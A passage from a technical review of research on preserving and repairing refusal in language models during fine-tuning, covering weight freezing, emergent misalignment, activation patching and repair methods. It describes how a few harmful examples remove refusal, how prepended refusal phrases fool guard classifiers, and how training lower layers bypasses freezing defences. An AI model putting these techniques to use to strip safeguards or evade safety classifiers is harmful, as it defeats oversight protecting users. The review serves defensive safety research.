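The researchers take the lower over-refusal as a sign that combining edits makes them more selective, but it could also come from halving each edit's strength, since weaker edits cause fewer refusals of every kind. A fair comparison would use single edits at half strength. Spillover could also explain the crime and hate result. Halving the crime edit barely reduced refusals of crime prompts, perhaps because the hate edit made up most of the loss. The sexual and health edits seem to compensate for each other less. On Llama-3.2-3B, combining them cut refusals of sexual prompts from 51.8% to 32.6%.

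### A mask for safety classifiers

Another weakness of the WildJailbreak figures for C-ΔΘ is that WildGuard, the guard model that produced them, can misclassify a harmful answer as a refusal if the answer begins with a refusing phrase. C-ΔΘ trains models to produce such phrases.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* traces this shortcut to WildGuard's training data, in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". The researchers added sentences such as "I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful responses without changing the rest. At least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful for 37.7% of the responses, compared with 0.7% for three neutral sentences. The refusing sentences also changed WildGuard's label from non-refusal to refusal for 51.5% of the responses.

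To remove the shortcut, the researchers learned a mask over attention heads and MLP neurons, using the same straight-through technique as SafeSeek. They trained the mask to split the guard model so that one part would reproduce its original verdicts on ordinary examples and the other would reproduce its mistaken verdicts on responses with an added refusal. They then permanently switched off the second part, which contained 0.7% to 8.6% of the components.

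Across seven guard models, the average share of harmful responses that escaped detection because of an added refusal fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The researchers trained the masks only on refusals at the start of a response, but failures also fell from 12.2% to 2.8% when the refusal came at the end. Recognition of genuine refusals dropped slightly, from 98.9% to 96.9%. This result is narrower than the one C-ΔΘ achieved between harm categories, possibly because the masks' training objective included examples of the behaviour that had to stay the same.

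Some guards, however, began to flag too many harmless responses. For the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama-Guard-3, the share of harmful responses it caught rose from 64.2% to 77.3%, but its F1 score, which combines that share with precision (the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful), fell slightly. These figures imply that precision dropped from about 70% to 56%.

The type of component removed also mattered. When the mask removed only neurons from WildGuard, failures at the start of a response fell to zero, but the guard caught 30% of harmful responses, down from 67%. An added refusal cannot hide a response that the guard already misses, so failures fell to zero partly because the guard was detecting less harm. A mask of only attention heads did not damage the classifier in this way, but 16.0% of harmful responses still escaped detection. The combined mask reduced this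 to 2.9% and kept the classifier working.

### Rescaling parts with a known function

Importance scores identify weights but don't show what else those weights do. Parameter decomposition is meant to show this before fine-tuning starts. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 parts, chosen so that only a few matter for any one token. Researchers can then label each part by the kinds of text on which it matters, and fine-tune the model by rescaling only selected parts.

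In 2026 researchers tried this on a model with 67 million parameters, aiming to make it unable to predict German text while keeping its English intact. They first rescaled 16 parts that their scores had linked to German. This usually damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian too, because the training objective protected only English and, as the labels showed, most of the 16 parts responded to foreign languages in general. When the researchers rescaled just the one part whose label mentioned only German, French and Spanish were almost unharmed. Italian was still damaged because the part also responded to Italian, which its label omitted.

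That edit trained a single number. It needed about 4 tokens of German text to succeed with little damage to English, compared with 32 for a LoRA, although the decomposition had already used much more German. A rank-1 LoRA on the same matrix still damaged all three other languages, so restricting training to the right matrix was not enough to protect them. The language experiment resembles adding refusal for one category, with French standing in for the categories that should not change. It is not known whether a large model has parts specific to legal or health refusals, and the overlap between C-ΔΘ's masks is a reason to doubt it.

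### Restricted training and unwanted generalisation

The spread of refusal from one category to others resembles a more serious problem called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as dangerous medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. If restricting which weights can change limited emergent misalignment, it might also keep refusal from spreading beyond the intended category.

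Limiting fine-tuning to a low-rank update does not seem to be enough to confine its effects to one category. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes earlier studies of emergent misalignment that used restrictions as tight as a rank-1 LoRA on a single weight matrix. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared several restrictions directly. They trained five models on unsafe answers about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers on those topics and on others, such as cooking.

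The two rates followed a regular pattern. If p_in is the unsafe rate on the training topic, p_out is the rate on another topic, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a normal distribution, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The slope b measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. When training could change every layer, models of different families and sizes fell close to the same line for each pair of topics. Lower learning rates and shorter training reduced the spread mainly because the model also learned less on the training topic. For Qwen2.5-14B, changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay shifted the slope by at most 0.13.

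Restricting training to the last three layers had a larger effect. For Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training all layers. Training the last layers gave a lower slope than training the first in 48 of 50 comparisons across all models and pairs of topics. Training only the first layers sometimes made the behaviour spread faster than training all layers did. In one case with OLMo-3-7B, the slope was 1.15 for the first layers, 0.82 for all layers and 0.69 for the last.

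The slopes from medical to do-it-yourself advice were 0.63 for the first layers and 0.37 for the last. Suppose, for illustration, that a is −0.5 in both cases. When 98% of the medical answers are unsafe, the formula gives 79% unsafe do-it-yourself answers for the first layers and 60% for the last. When only 16% are unsafe, it gives 13% and 19%, so the order reverses. Training late layers therefore helps mainly when the model learns the narrow behaviour well, and even then much of that behaviour can spread.

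The effect of depth also depends on the behaviour. When the researchers trained models to flatter users excessively, the flattery spread almost completely to other topics, whichever layers they trained. Refusal could follow either pattern, and confining the C-ΔΘ edit to late layers would be a simple test. The channels it selects in Llama-3.1-8B are mostly in early layers, where unsafe advice spread fastest.

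Other ways to limit emergent misalignment do not depend on where in the model the changes are made. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping training early avoided the misalignment completely in most cases while keeping over 90% of performance on the task. Medical fine-tuning was an exception, because the misalignment appeared as soon as the model learned the task. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several changes to the training process and got the best overall results from mixing in selected safety data.

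When Orgad and colleagues deleted a small set of weights before narrow fine-tuning, the models still learned the narrow behaviour but became much less misaligned elsewhere. Deleting weights selected for one training topic often reduced misalignment from training on another. Deleting random weights did not help, and neither did deleting the weights whose removal reduced ordinary harmful answers, so this misalignment and ordinary harmful answers seem to depend on different weights.

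*BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises any strengthening of a fixed set of the model's internal features during fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six training topics, without loss of quality on the task. The misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through features or layers that the penalty did not cover.

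## Freezing safety-critical weights during later fine-tuning

Freezing weights is a simpler protection than BLOCK-EM's penalty on internal features. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers would freeze the weights that matter most for refusal and train the rest on the customer's task.

Freezing safety-critical weights can work only if those weights are enough to keep the model refusing and changes to the other weights cannot cancel their effect. The second condition is doubtful because later layers can cancel what earlier ones contribute. The defence also requires the company to run the training itself, since anyone with a copy of the weights can train all of them.

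### Training only the least sensitive weights

Qi and colleagues got the best results. Their method, Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), trains only weights with low scores on ESI, their estimate of how strongly a small change in a weight affects safety. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on news classification, medical questions and GSM8K mathematics problems, using 2,000 to 4,000 examples per task, and compared SPA with training an equal number of randomly chosen weights. GPT-4o again graded the responses, with the same strict standard for a successful attack. The table shows the results for mathematics, in per cent.

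| Model | GSM8K accuracy: before, random, SPA | HarmBench attack success: before, random, SPA | WildJailbreak attack success: before, random, SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.1, 77.8, 78.0 | 15.0, 26.1, 15.6 | 30.5, 47.1, 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1, 79.5, 79.8 | 32.0, 43.4, 32.6 | 58.0, 75.8, 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 74.5, 80.9, 81.3 | 13.0, 23.7, 13.1 | 36.0, 52.8, 37.9 |

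Results on the other two tasks were almost the same. Across all nine combinations of model and task, the HarmBench rate rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points with SPA and by 8.8 to 11.4 with the random mask. The WildJailbreak rate rose by about 2 points with SPA and by 15 to 18 with the random mask. The models learned the tasks equally well with either mask.

In these experiments, Qi and colleagues trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores and froze the other 90%, although their description of SPA as freezing the safety-critical weights suggests a small protected set. They did not test whether freezing only the 1% that they had trained to strengthen refusal, a much weaker restriction, would have been enough. A random 10% of the weights includes about a tenth of the most sensitive ones, so the comparison shows that changing some of these does harm, but not how many of them a provider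 would have to freeze.

SPA should work when updates are small, because slight changes to weights with tiny safety gradients have little effect on safety, whatever the task. But the gradients are computed before fine-tuning, so the scores don't capture how the trained weights' effect on safety can grow as those weights change.

Qi and colleagues also compared SPA with RSN-Tune, a method from Zhao's group. RSN-Tune raised the HarmBench rate by 7.7 to 9.9 points. Qi and colleagues describe it as training the safety neurons that do not overlap with neurons needed for general ability, whereas Li and Kim describe it as freezing those neurons. If the baseline did train the safety neurons, its poor result does not show how well freezing them would have worked.

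### Freezing neurons and channels

Li and Kim froze far less of the model. Their smaller mask, described earlier, covers about 7% of Llama-2-7B-chat. Their larger mask adds all the remaining units that serve both safety and utility, for a total of about 72%. They fine-tuned three models on the instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly or on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of responses to HEx-PHI's harmful prompts that Llama-Guard classified as unsafe.

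| Model and training data | Before | Nothing frozen | Smaller mask frozen | Larger mask frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 2.4 | 18.4 | 12.1 | 7.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 2.4 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 13.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 2.4 | 17.9 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 5.8 | 33.9 | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 5.8 | 60.0 | 51.8 | 42.1 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 45.5 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 67.8 |
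| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 45.5 | 93.9 | 89.4 | 80.3 |

In Llama-2, freezing 7% of the model prevented about two-fifths of the increase in unsafe responses. In Llama-3 it prevented only 11–15%, although Li and Kim also froze the first 12 layers of that model to save computation. They attribute the poor result for Mistral to its weak safety training, since nearly half of its responses were unsafe before fine-tuning. The larger mask always helped more, but usually not in proportion to its size. In a separate test on Llama-2, the benefit levelled off once the frozen shared units made up about 9% of the model.

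Freezing weights can preserve refusal just because the model learns less during fine-tuning. Li and Kim guarded against this by training the models with frozen weights for twice as many epochs, so that their final training loss was no higher than that of the unrestricted models. Accuracy on ten ordinary benchmarks was also similar with and without freezing. These results are good evidence that the protection did not come from a failure to learn the task.

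They did not freeze a random set of equal size, so it is less clear that the choice of units matters. The closest they came to such a control was a comparison with Zhao's neurons. When they extended Zhao's selection to 6.3% of Llama-2 and froze it during training on Alpaca, Llama-Guard classified 12.4% of the HEx-PHI responses as unsafe, compared with 12.1% for their own selection, a difference of one response in 330. Their selection did better on AdvBench, with 1.7% unsafe responses instead of 3.5%. Two rather different rankings thus gave similar protection on one test, as one would expect if many choices of a few per cent of the model work about equally well.

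Freezing the mask also gave some protection against jailbreaks. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, adversarial suffixes succeeded on 53% of a sample of HarmBench prompts, up from 33% before. With the smaller mask frozen during fine-tuning, they succeeded on 40%.

Li and Kim attribute the loss of safety to a change in what units do. They rescored Llama-2's units after training it on Dolly and found that about two-thirds of those that had mattered only for safety now mattered for utility too. The categories come from rankings, so a small shift can move a unit near a cutoff into a different category. The finding is therefore compatible with a gradual change spread over many units.

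### Freezing up to two-thirds of the weights

Ordinary data did far more damage in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples while freezing the individual weights with the highest safety scores, including those that also matter for utility. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, scored by the absence of refusal phrases.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
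|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 10% | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 29% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing two-thirds of the weights cut the attack success rate by more than half after fine-tuning on 10 examples, but made little difference with 100. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. They did not compare their mask with a random one, so part of the benefit at 10 examples may come from having fewer weights to train.

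Li and Kim's mask reduced mild damage to refusal, but nobody has tested it against damage as severe as that in Wei's experiment. Both groups tested Llama-2-7B-chat on prompts from AdvBench and scored the answers by refusal phrases. With nothing frozen, the attack success rate was 94% after 100 examples in Wei's experiment and 5.3% after all 52,000 Alpaca examples in Li and Kim's, so Wei's training evidently disrupted refusal much more. Li and Kim present their own method as far more robust because they froze about 7% of the model and trained on the whole dataset, but the number of examples is a poor guide to how much training changed the model.

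### How refusal fades without harmful data

None of these datasets asks a model to comply with harmful requests, so it is not obvious why refusal should fade at all. In 2026, researchers followed a model's parameters throughout benign fine-tuning instead of comparing only the start and the end. They found that the weights drift step by step towards directions associated with dangerous behaviour. If u is the update that one training example causes, d a danger direction and s a safety direction, they score the example's risk by the difference between two projections:

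risk = (u · d) − (u · s)

Examples differ in how much they contribute to the drift, and the score predicted these differences across several architectures and model sizes.

Small contributions matter because they accumulate. Suppose each of 1,000 training steps moves the weights 0.001 along d. The total is 1.0 if every step has the same sign, but typically about 0.03 if the signs are random, because the steps mostly cancel. A slight but consistent tendency in ordinary data can therefore move the weights further along d than larger random steps would. The finding also fits the overlap that Ponkshe's group observed between the weight changes from harmful and from mathematical training.

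On this account, freezing slows the drift without stopping it. If the frozen weights supply 60% of the movement along d, the model still moves at 40% of the original rate and reaches the same point after two and a half times as many steps. This is a simplification, since the other weights may also update differently, but it matches Wei's table, where the mask delayed the loss of refusal but barely reduced it in the end. SPA would do better because the weights it trains have almost no component along any direction that matters for safety, at least at the start.

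### Finding a depth where refusal returns

A harder test is to fine-tune on data that directly teaches compliance with harmful requests. Lee and colleagues did this with six chat models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (a relative of Llama), two sizes of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. At most 100 harmful examples brought refusal close to zero in every model.

The damaged models' activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on the original Llama model's activations and applied it to the damaged versions without retraining. It ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one at least 89% of the time. The same prompts were almost as separable in models that had never had safety training, which makes this weaker evidence that the safety training survived.

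To find where refusal had broken down, they used activation patching. They ran the original and damaged models side by side on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the damaged model's residual stream with the original's, both for the prompt and for each token of the answer. The damaged model's remaining layers then finished the computation. If the patched model refuses, those layers can still produce a refusal when they receive the right input.

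Refusal recovered abruptly over a few layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of prompts, patching layer 15 on 77–91%, and patching layer 18 on 90–93%. Lee and colleagues define the recovery depth as the first tested layer where patching produces at least half the refusal rate that patching the last layer does. This depth was around the middle of the network in four models, about two-thirds of the way up in Qwen and four-fifths of the way up in Yi.

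Inserting another model's activations might make an answer break off into a generic refusal regardless of their content, so the researchers also inserted activations that the original Llama model had produced for other prompts. Activations from a harmless prompt restored refusal on at most 10% of requests at any layer, while those from a different harmful prompt restored it on about half in the middle layers. Recovery thus depends on what the original model had computed about a harmful request.

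### Freezing every layer up to that depth

If correct activations at layer 15 are enough for Llama to refuse, as the patching result suggests, then freezing the layers up to that point should preserve both those activations and refusal. Lee and colleagues tested this defence by freezing every layer up to an estimate of each model's recovery depth and repeating the training with 100 harmful examples.

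A control froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. Freezing more than half of a model might weaken any training, and the control separates that effect from the effect of which layers are frozen. The table gives percentages on AdvBench prompts as ranges over three runs. A response counts as a refusal if it is coherent and contains a refusal phrase. Llama-Guard judged which responses were unsafe.

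| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal: original model | Refusal: layers frozen | Unsafe: nothing frozen | Unsafe: layers frozen | Unsafe: equal number frozen at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | first 18 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 96–97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | first 16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 | 89–92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | first 17 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 | 84–88 |
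| OLMo-2-13B | first 21 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 89–96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | first 32 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 77–89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | first 40 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 | 92–97 |

Refusal was as low as if nothing had been frozen, but the models produced less unsafe content. The control shows that most of this benefit came from freezing the lower layers in particular, although the two ranges overlap for Qwen. The control is also less informative for the deepest masks, because any two sets of 40 layers in a 48-layer model share at least 32.

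The difference between the two scores comes from responses that neither refuse nor help, like the earlier one about stealing company data. With layers frozen, these responses were fluent, had a median length of 55 words, and included a legal or ethical warning two-thirds of the time. They made up more than half of all responses in OLMo-2-13B but only 9% in Llama. A provider that cares about harmful content would therefore get some protection in most of these models, but none of the models would reliably refuse a harmful request.

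These runs used LoRA, which might have made it easier to bypass the frozen layers. When Lee and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with ordinary fine-tuning of all the unfrozen weights, the refusal rate again fell to 0–1%. Llama-Guard rated 67–85% of the responses unsafe, compared with 96–98% when nothing was frozen.

They also tested "safety layers", the blocks of middle layers that SafeLayer selects and freezes, on the four models with published blocks: Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini. After training on 100 harmful examples with those blocks frozen, refusal was between 0% and 19%, down from at least 93%. Freezing a block of the same size higher in the model gave about the same result, and a slightly better one in Llama-2.

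The original tests of SafeLayer used ordinary instruction data and backdoor data, and the method does help on ordinary data. When Li and Kim trained Llama-2 on Alpaca with SafeLayer's recommended layers frozen (28% of the model), Llama-Guard rated 12.1% of HEx-PHI responses unsafe, down from 18.4% with nothing frozen. Freezing the same number of weights, chosen by Li and Kim's own scores, reduced the figure to 8.2%.

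### Where the change moves

Harmful training on the unrestricted Llama model also alters layers 18 to 31, but those changes alone are not enough to stop refusal, since patching layer 15 restores it while they remain in place. When the first 18 layers were frozen, training could change only the upper layers, and it stopped refusal by changing them differently. The recovery depth therefore described the result of the unrestricted run, not the only way training could stop refusal.

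Lee and colleagues repeated the patching test on Llama with different numbers of layers frozen.

| Layers frozen | Recovery depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

The recovery depth has to lie above the frozen layers, because the original and damaged models are identical in those layers and patching there does nothing. With layers 0–17 frozen, however, it moved to layer 27 or 28, much further than the minimum shift to 18 or 19. Patching in the opposite direction gave a consistent result. Inserting the damaged model's activations into the original at layer 28 cut refusal from at least 93% to zero, while activations from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left it at 78–85%.

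Such a large move occurred only in Llama. The recovery depth was two layers above the frozen layers in Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, and two to nine layers above them in the other models. The results for those models show that the lower layers were not essential to the loss of refusal, but are weaker evidence that the damage tends to move to a particular second location.

With every layer except the last frozen, OLMo-2-13B still refused 90–96% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning and gave no unsafe responses. OLMo-2-7B refused 66–73%. The other four models refused at most 13%, although Qwen's responses were almost never unsafe. Lee and colleagues also found that training only the first four layers reduced refusal to 32% or less in all six models. Training those layers would therefore bypass a defence that freezes only a block in the middle.

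### Small amounts of harmful data

Freezing can also help considerably when a customer's dataset accidentally contains a few harmful examples. Five harmful examples were enough to reduce refusal to 0–5% in the Llama model with no layers frozen. Freezing the first 18 layers kept refusal at its original level of 91–96%, while freezing the top 18 layers kept it at only 16–24%. The protection held at 10 examples but had collapsed by 25.

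The limit differs between models. At 25 examples, freezing kept refusal at 95–98% in OLMo-2-7B, 33–60% in Qwen and 21–52% in Tulu. In Yi, at 10 examples, the control protected refusal almost as well as freezing the lower layers, so the location of the frozen weights may not have mattered. OLMo-2-13B could not be tested in this range because 5 or 10 examples did not remove its refusal even without freezing.

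Lee and colleagues then mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data for Llama, with 100 examples in total. The figures are percentages over three runs.

| Harmful share of the data | Refusal: nothing frozen | Refusal: first 18 layers frozen | Refusal: last 18 layers frozen | Unsafe: first 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10 | 74–92 | 2–6 | 8–16 |
| 15% | 0–2 | 8–14 | 0–2 | 42–66 |
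| 35% | 0–2 | 0–4 | 0–2 | 64–86 |

At 5%, the model with frozen weights kept most of its refusals, did not refuse any of XSTest's harmless prompts and still learned the task. Its loss on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 when nothing was frozen, so freezing slightly reduced how much it learned.

Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing protects a customer whose data is accidentally a few per cent harmful, but this may be too optimistic for larger datasets. At 5%, a dataset of 100 examples contains five harmful ones, and freezing also worked with five harmful examples when there was no other data. A dataset of 10,000 would contain 500, and freezing failed in all six models with 100. Diluting the harmful examples with 9,500 ordinary ones might help, but no experiment has tested whether the protection depends on the percentage of harmful examples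 or their number.

### What the outcome depends on

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the data. In the earlier three-by-three example, the model refused as long as the second output, 0.3 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.7, stayed above zero. Suppose ordinary training lowers every trainable weight in that row by 0.25 as a side effect. If no weights are frozen, the output drops to −0.05 and the model stops refusing. If the 0.9 weight is frozen, the output drops only to 0.2, so the model still refuses.

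With harmful data, however, the loss stays high until the model complies, so training keeps lowering the two weights that can still move. Once each has fallen by more than 0.35, the model no longer refuses. Measurements on Llama are consistent with this. As Lee and colleagues froze more layers, the norm of the whole update fell to 55% of its unrestricted size, but the average norm in each matrix that could still change rose to 157%.

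The example is also consistent with Wei's result with ordinary data. If the side effect grows from 0.25 to 0.4, the output falls below zero even with the largest weight frozen. This takes no harmful examples, only enough training in a consistent direction. The size of the update therefore matters as much as the type of data. The studies would be easier to compare if they reported how far the weights moved and how much refusal the same training removed with nothing frozen. Qi and colleagues did not report the loss of refusal with nothing frozen for SPA.

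Freezing a larger share of a model does not necessarily protect refusal better. Li and Kim reduced the damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca by freezing 7% of Llama-2's weights, while Lee and colleagues froze 83% of Yi's layers and still lost nearly all refusals after training on harmful data. Which weights remain trainable may matter more. The layers that Lee's group left trainable probably included many weights with a strong influence on refusal, whereas SPA trains only the 10% with the weakest influence. Whether harmful training could still remove refusal through that 10% is unknown, because Qi and colleagues tested only ordinary tasks. Repeating their experiment with a few harmful examples in the data, and then with a hundred, would show whether SPA withstands more harmful data than freezing layers does.

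## Repairing refusal after fine-tuning and spreading it over more weights

A provider can still try to repair the model after fine-tuning if freezing failed or was never done. Repeating the safety training could erase some of what the model learned from the customer's data, so most repairs try to undo only the part of the update that harmed refusal. This can work only if the refusal mechanism has largely survived. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) gives some evidence that it can. Removing neurons that the reasoning model R1 uses for reasoning restored its safe behaviour, so learning to reason had not destroyed the mechanism.

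Developers can also prepare a model before release by training it to refuse even when its most important safety neurons are switched off.

### Transplanting weights from a safer model

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NLSR*, repair a model by copying values into it from a safer one. Their models learn both safety and the customer's task through LoRA, so the repair changes only entries of the thin matrices A and B. It has four steps:

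1. Build a reference model that is safer than the original. Let W₀ be the adapter after supervised fine-tuning and W₁ the adapter after a preference method such as DPO. The reference is W₁ + β × (W₁ − W₀), which continues in the direction that preference training took. With β = 0.9, an entry that is 0.10 in W₀ and 0.14 in W₁ becomes 0.176.
2. Find the main directions of each layer's output on safety data, much as Wei's group did, and use them to select the 20% of LoRA entries that matter most.
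3. Compare these entries in the reference and the fine-tuned model, layer by layer. A partly random draw picks the layers to repair, favouring those where the two differ most.
4. In those layers, overwrite the selected entries with the reference's values and keep the rest.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to classify as positive or negative, but also some harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that the classifier beaver-dam-7b labelled unsafe.

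| Harmful share of the data | No repair | SafeLoRA | NLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.2 | 37.5 | 8.1 |
| 5% | 56.6 | 52.1 | 20.4 |
| 30% | 73.8 | 59.3 | 27.3 |

The repair did not reduce accuracy on the reviews, which averaged 95.1% with it and 94.8% without. The share of unsafe responses also depended on which entries were transplanted. At a harmful share of 5%, transplanting random entries left 46.1% of responses unsafe, compared with 30–31% for entries chosen by Wanda or SNIP.

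However, more than half of the benefit came from making the reference safer than the original model. After fine-tuning on news classification, 55.7% of responses were unsafe. A transplant reduced this to 44.4% without the extra step in the direction of safety, and to 29.9% with it. Results for mathematics were similar. NLSR therefore adds new safety training as well as restoring what fine-tuning removed. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the paper's main results give 19.7% rather than 29.9% for news classification, with what appear to be the same settings.

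The repair reduced unsafe responses only from 53.3% to 46.6% in a model whose only safety training was supervised fine-tuning. Yi and colleagues attribute this to weaker safety training. Their formula may also contribute, because it amplifies the difference between two adapters, and that difference is zero if both are the supervised one. They did not measure over-refusal, an obvious risk of extrapolating a reference model beyond its training.

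Behrouzi and colleagues also propose that a provider save the small NeST update that taught the original model to refuse, then use it to restore safety in fine-tuned versions with a short round of training.

### Resetting changes that oppose safety

In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) reset the weights changed by the harmful part of an update to their original values, instead of copying values from a safer model. Their method, IRR (identify, remove, recalibrate), starts by fine-tuning a copy of the original model on 1,000 harmful answers. Subtracting the copy's weights from the original's gives the direction of change that makes the model safer for each weight.

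A change made by the customer's training counts as unsafe if it goes the other way and the weight is important for refusal. IRR measures importance by the average squared gradient on refusals, a version of the Fisher value. In this example, it removes the two most important of the three changes that oppose safety:

```
weight                              1       2       3       4
change during fine-tuning         +0.02   -0.03   -0.01   +0.04
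direction that is safer             +       +       +       -
change opposes safety               no      yes     yes     yes
importance for refusal             0.9     0.8     0.1     0.7
change after removal              +0.02     0     -0.01     0
```

Removing a change can also harm the customer's task, so IRR adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. If dᵢ is the change it removed from weight i and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the adjustment is

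−( dᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ ) × (column i of H⁻¹)

For example, if two weights nearly always receive the same input, raising one can make up for lowering the other, and H can be used to find such pairs.

Wu and colleagues tested the repair on Llama-2-7B-chat after fine-tuning it on ordinary mathematics or code. They used a judge model, MD-Judge, to measure the percentage of safe responses. RESTA, an earlier repair, adds the safer direction to every weight.

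| Training and repair | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on jailbreaks | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no repair | 80.1 | 35.3 | 43.1 |
| SafeLoRA | 99.9 | 82.9 | 22.6 |
| RESTA | 99.3 | 77.0 | 41.9 |
| IRR | 99.6 | 79.7 | 42.9 |
| Code, no repair | 70.0 | 27.4 | 19.0 |
| SafeLoRA | 99.9 | 79.4 | 11.9 |
| RESTA | 98.8 | 78.6 | 14.9 |
| IRR | 99.0 | 81.1 | 19.0 |

IRR restored nearly all of the lost safety while barely reducing task performance. For mathematics, SafeLoRA's safety scores are within 0.04 points of the original model's and its task score is about half the fine-tuned model's, so it probably undid most of the fine-tuning.

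The simplest part of IRR, the test for opposing directions, seems to matter more than the most elaborate part, the final adjustment. Without the test, the repair reduced task performance much more at the same level of safety. Omitting the final adjustment made only a small difference.

### Removing the largest directions of an update

NLSR and IRR both need a reference for what safer or less safe weights look like. Lee and colleagues tested a repair that needs only the original and fine-tuned weights. It uses singular value decomposition to split the update to each matrix into rank-1 parts, then deletes the largest few. The updates came from rank-16 LoRAs, so each had at most 16 parts.

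The researchers first trained only the attention matrices for three epochs on 5 to 100 harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused after the repair, across all runs where training had removed refusal.

| Model | Largest part removed | Largest two | Largest four | Two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4–98 | 76–100 | 94–98 | 0–14 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 94–100 | 100 | 100 | 0–6 |
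| OLMo-2-7B | 98–100 | 100 | 100 | 0–26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88–100 | 100 | 100 | 0–26 |

The repair restored refusal of harmful prompts without making the models refuse everything. In a check on 12 runs, the repaired models refused 94% of AdvBench's harmful prompts and 0.8% of XSTest's harmless ones, compared with 95.5% and 3.5% for the original models.

Lee and colleagues point out that the random control is weak, because two random directions usually contain much less of the update than the largest two. Removing the largest two might help simply because it undoes most of the fine-tuning. They did match the amount removed when they tested a repair similar to SafeLoRA on Llama. The repair cut the update to 8–17% of its original norm and restored refusal to 80–96%, while shrinking the whole update to the same size restored it to 28–78%. The choice of directions therefore mattered in that repair,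 but undoing most of the update accounted for a good part of the recovery.

Ordinary changes to the training also made the two-part repair much less effective. In Llama-3.1-8B, it restored 99% of the original refusal rate after the short attention-only training. The figure fell to 74% when the LoRA also covered the MLP matrices, and to 35% when that wider LoRA was trained for eight epochs instead of three.

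The wider update became more concentrated with longer training, with its two largest parts making up 50% of its squared norm after one epoch and 61% after eight. But its average norm also rose, from 0.20 to 0.70, so the repair left a much larger remainder. These averages imply that the remainder had a norm of about 0.44 after eight epochs, larger than that of the entire update after two (0.32).

An attacker who knew of the repair defeated it completely.

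The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes low sensitivity to the customer's training settings as an advantage of Antidote, which repairs a model by deleting harmful weights after fine-tuning. Lee's group did not test Antidote, but the group's results are a reason to test every repair for this sensitivity, using different adapters and training lengths.

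How much the repair reduces performance on the customer's task depends on the measure. In nine Llama runs on 100 examples, of which 5–35% were harmful, Lee and colleagues removed as few parts as they could while restoring refusal. The repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in the probability they assigned to the correct answers, but only 28% of the improvement in ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the text they wrote matched those answers. ROUGE-L may be more relevant because the customer sees the written text.

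A provider would also need to know when the repair had failed. Lee and colleagues tried a warning signal based on how evenly an update spreads over its directions, and calibrated it on 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama. It missed 11 of 14 failures, and 10 of those came from ordinary harmful fine-tuning. Such a signal may not distinguish updates that the repair can't fix from harmless ones.

### Copying the output of 17 attention heads

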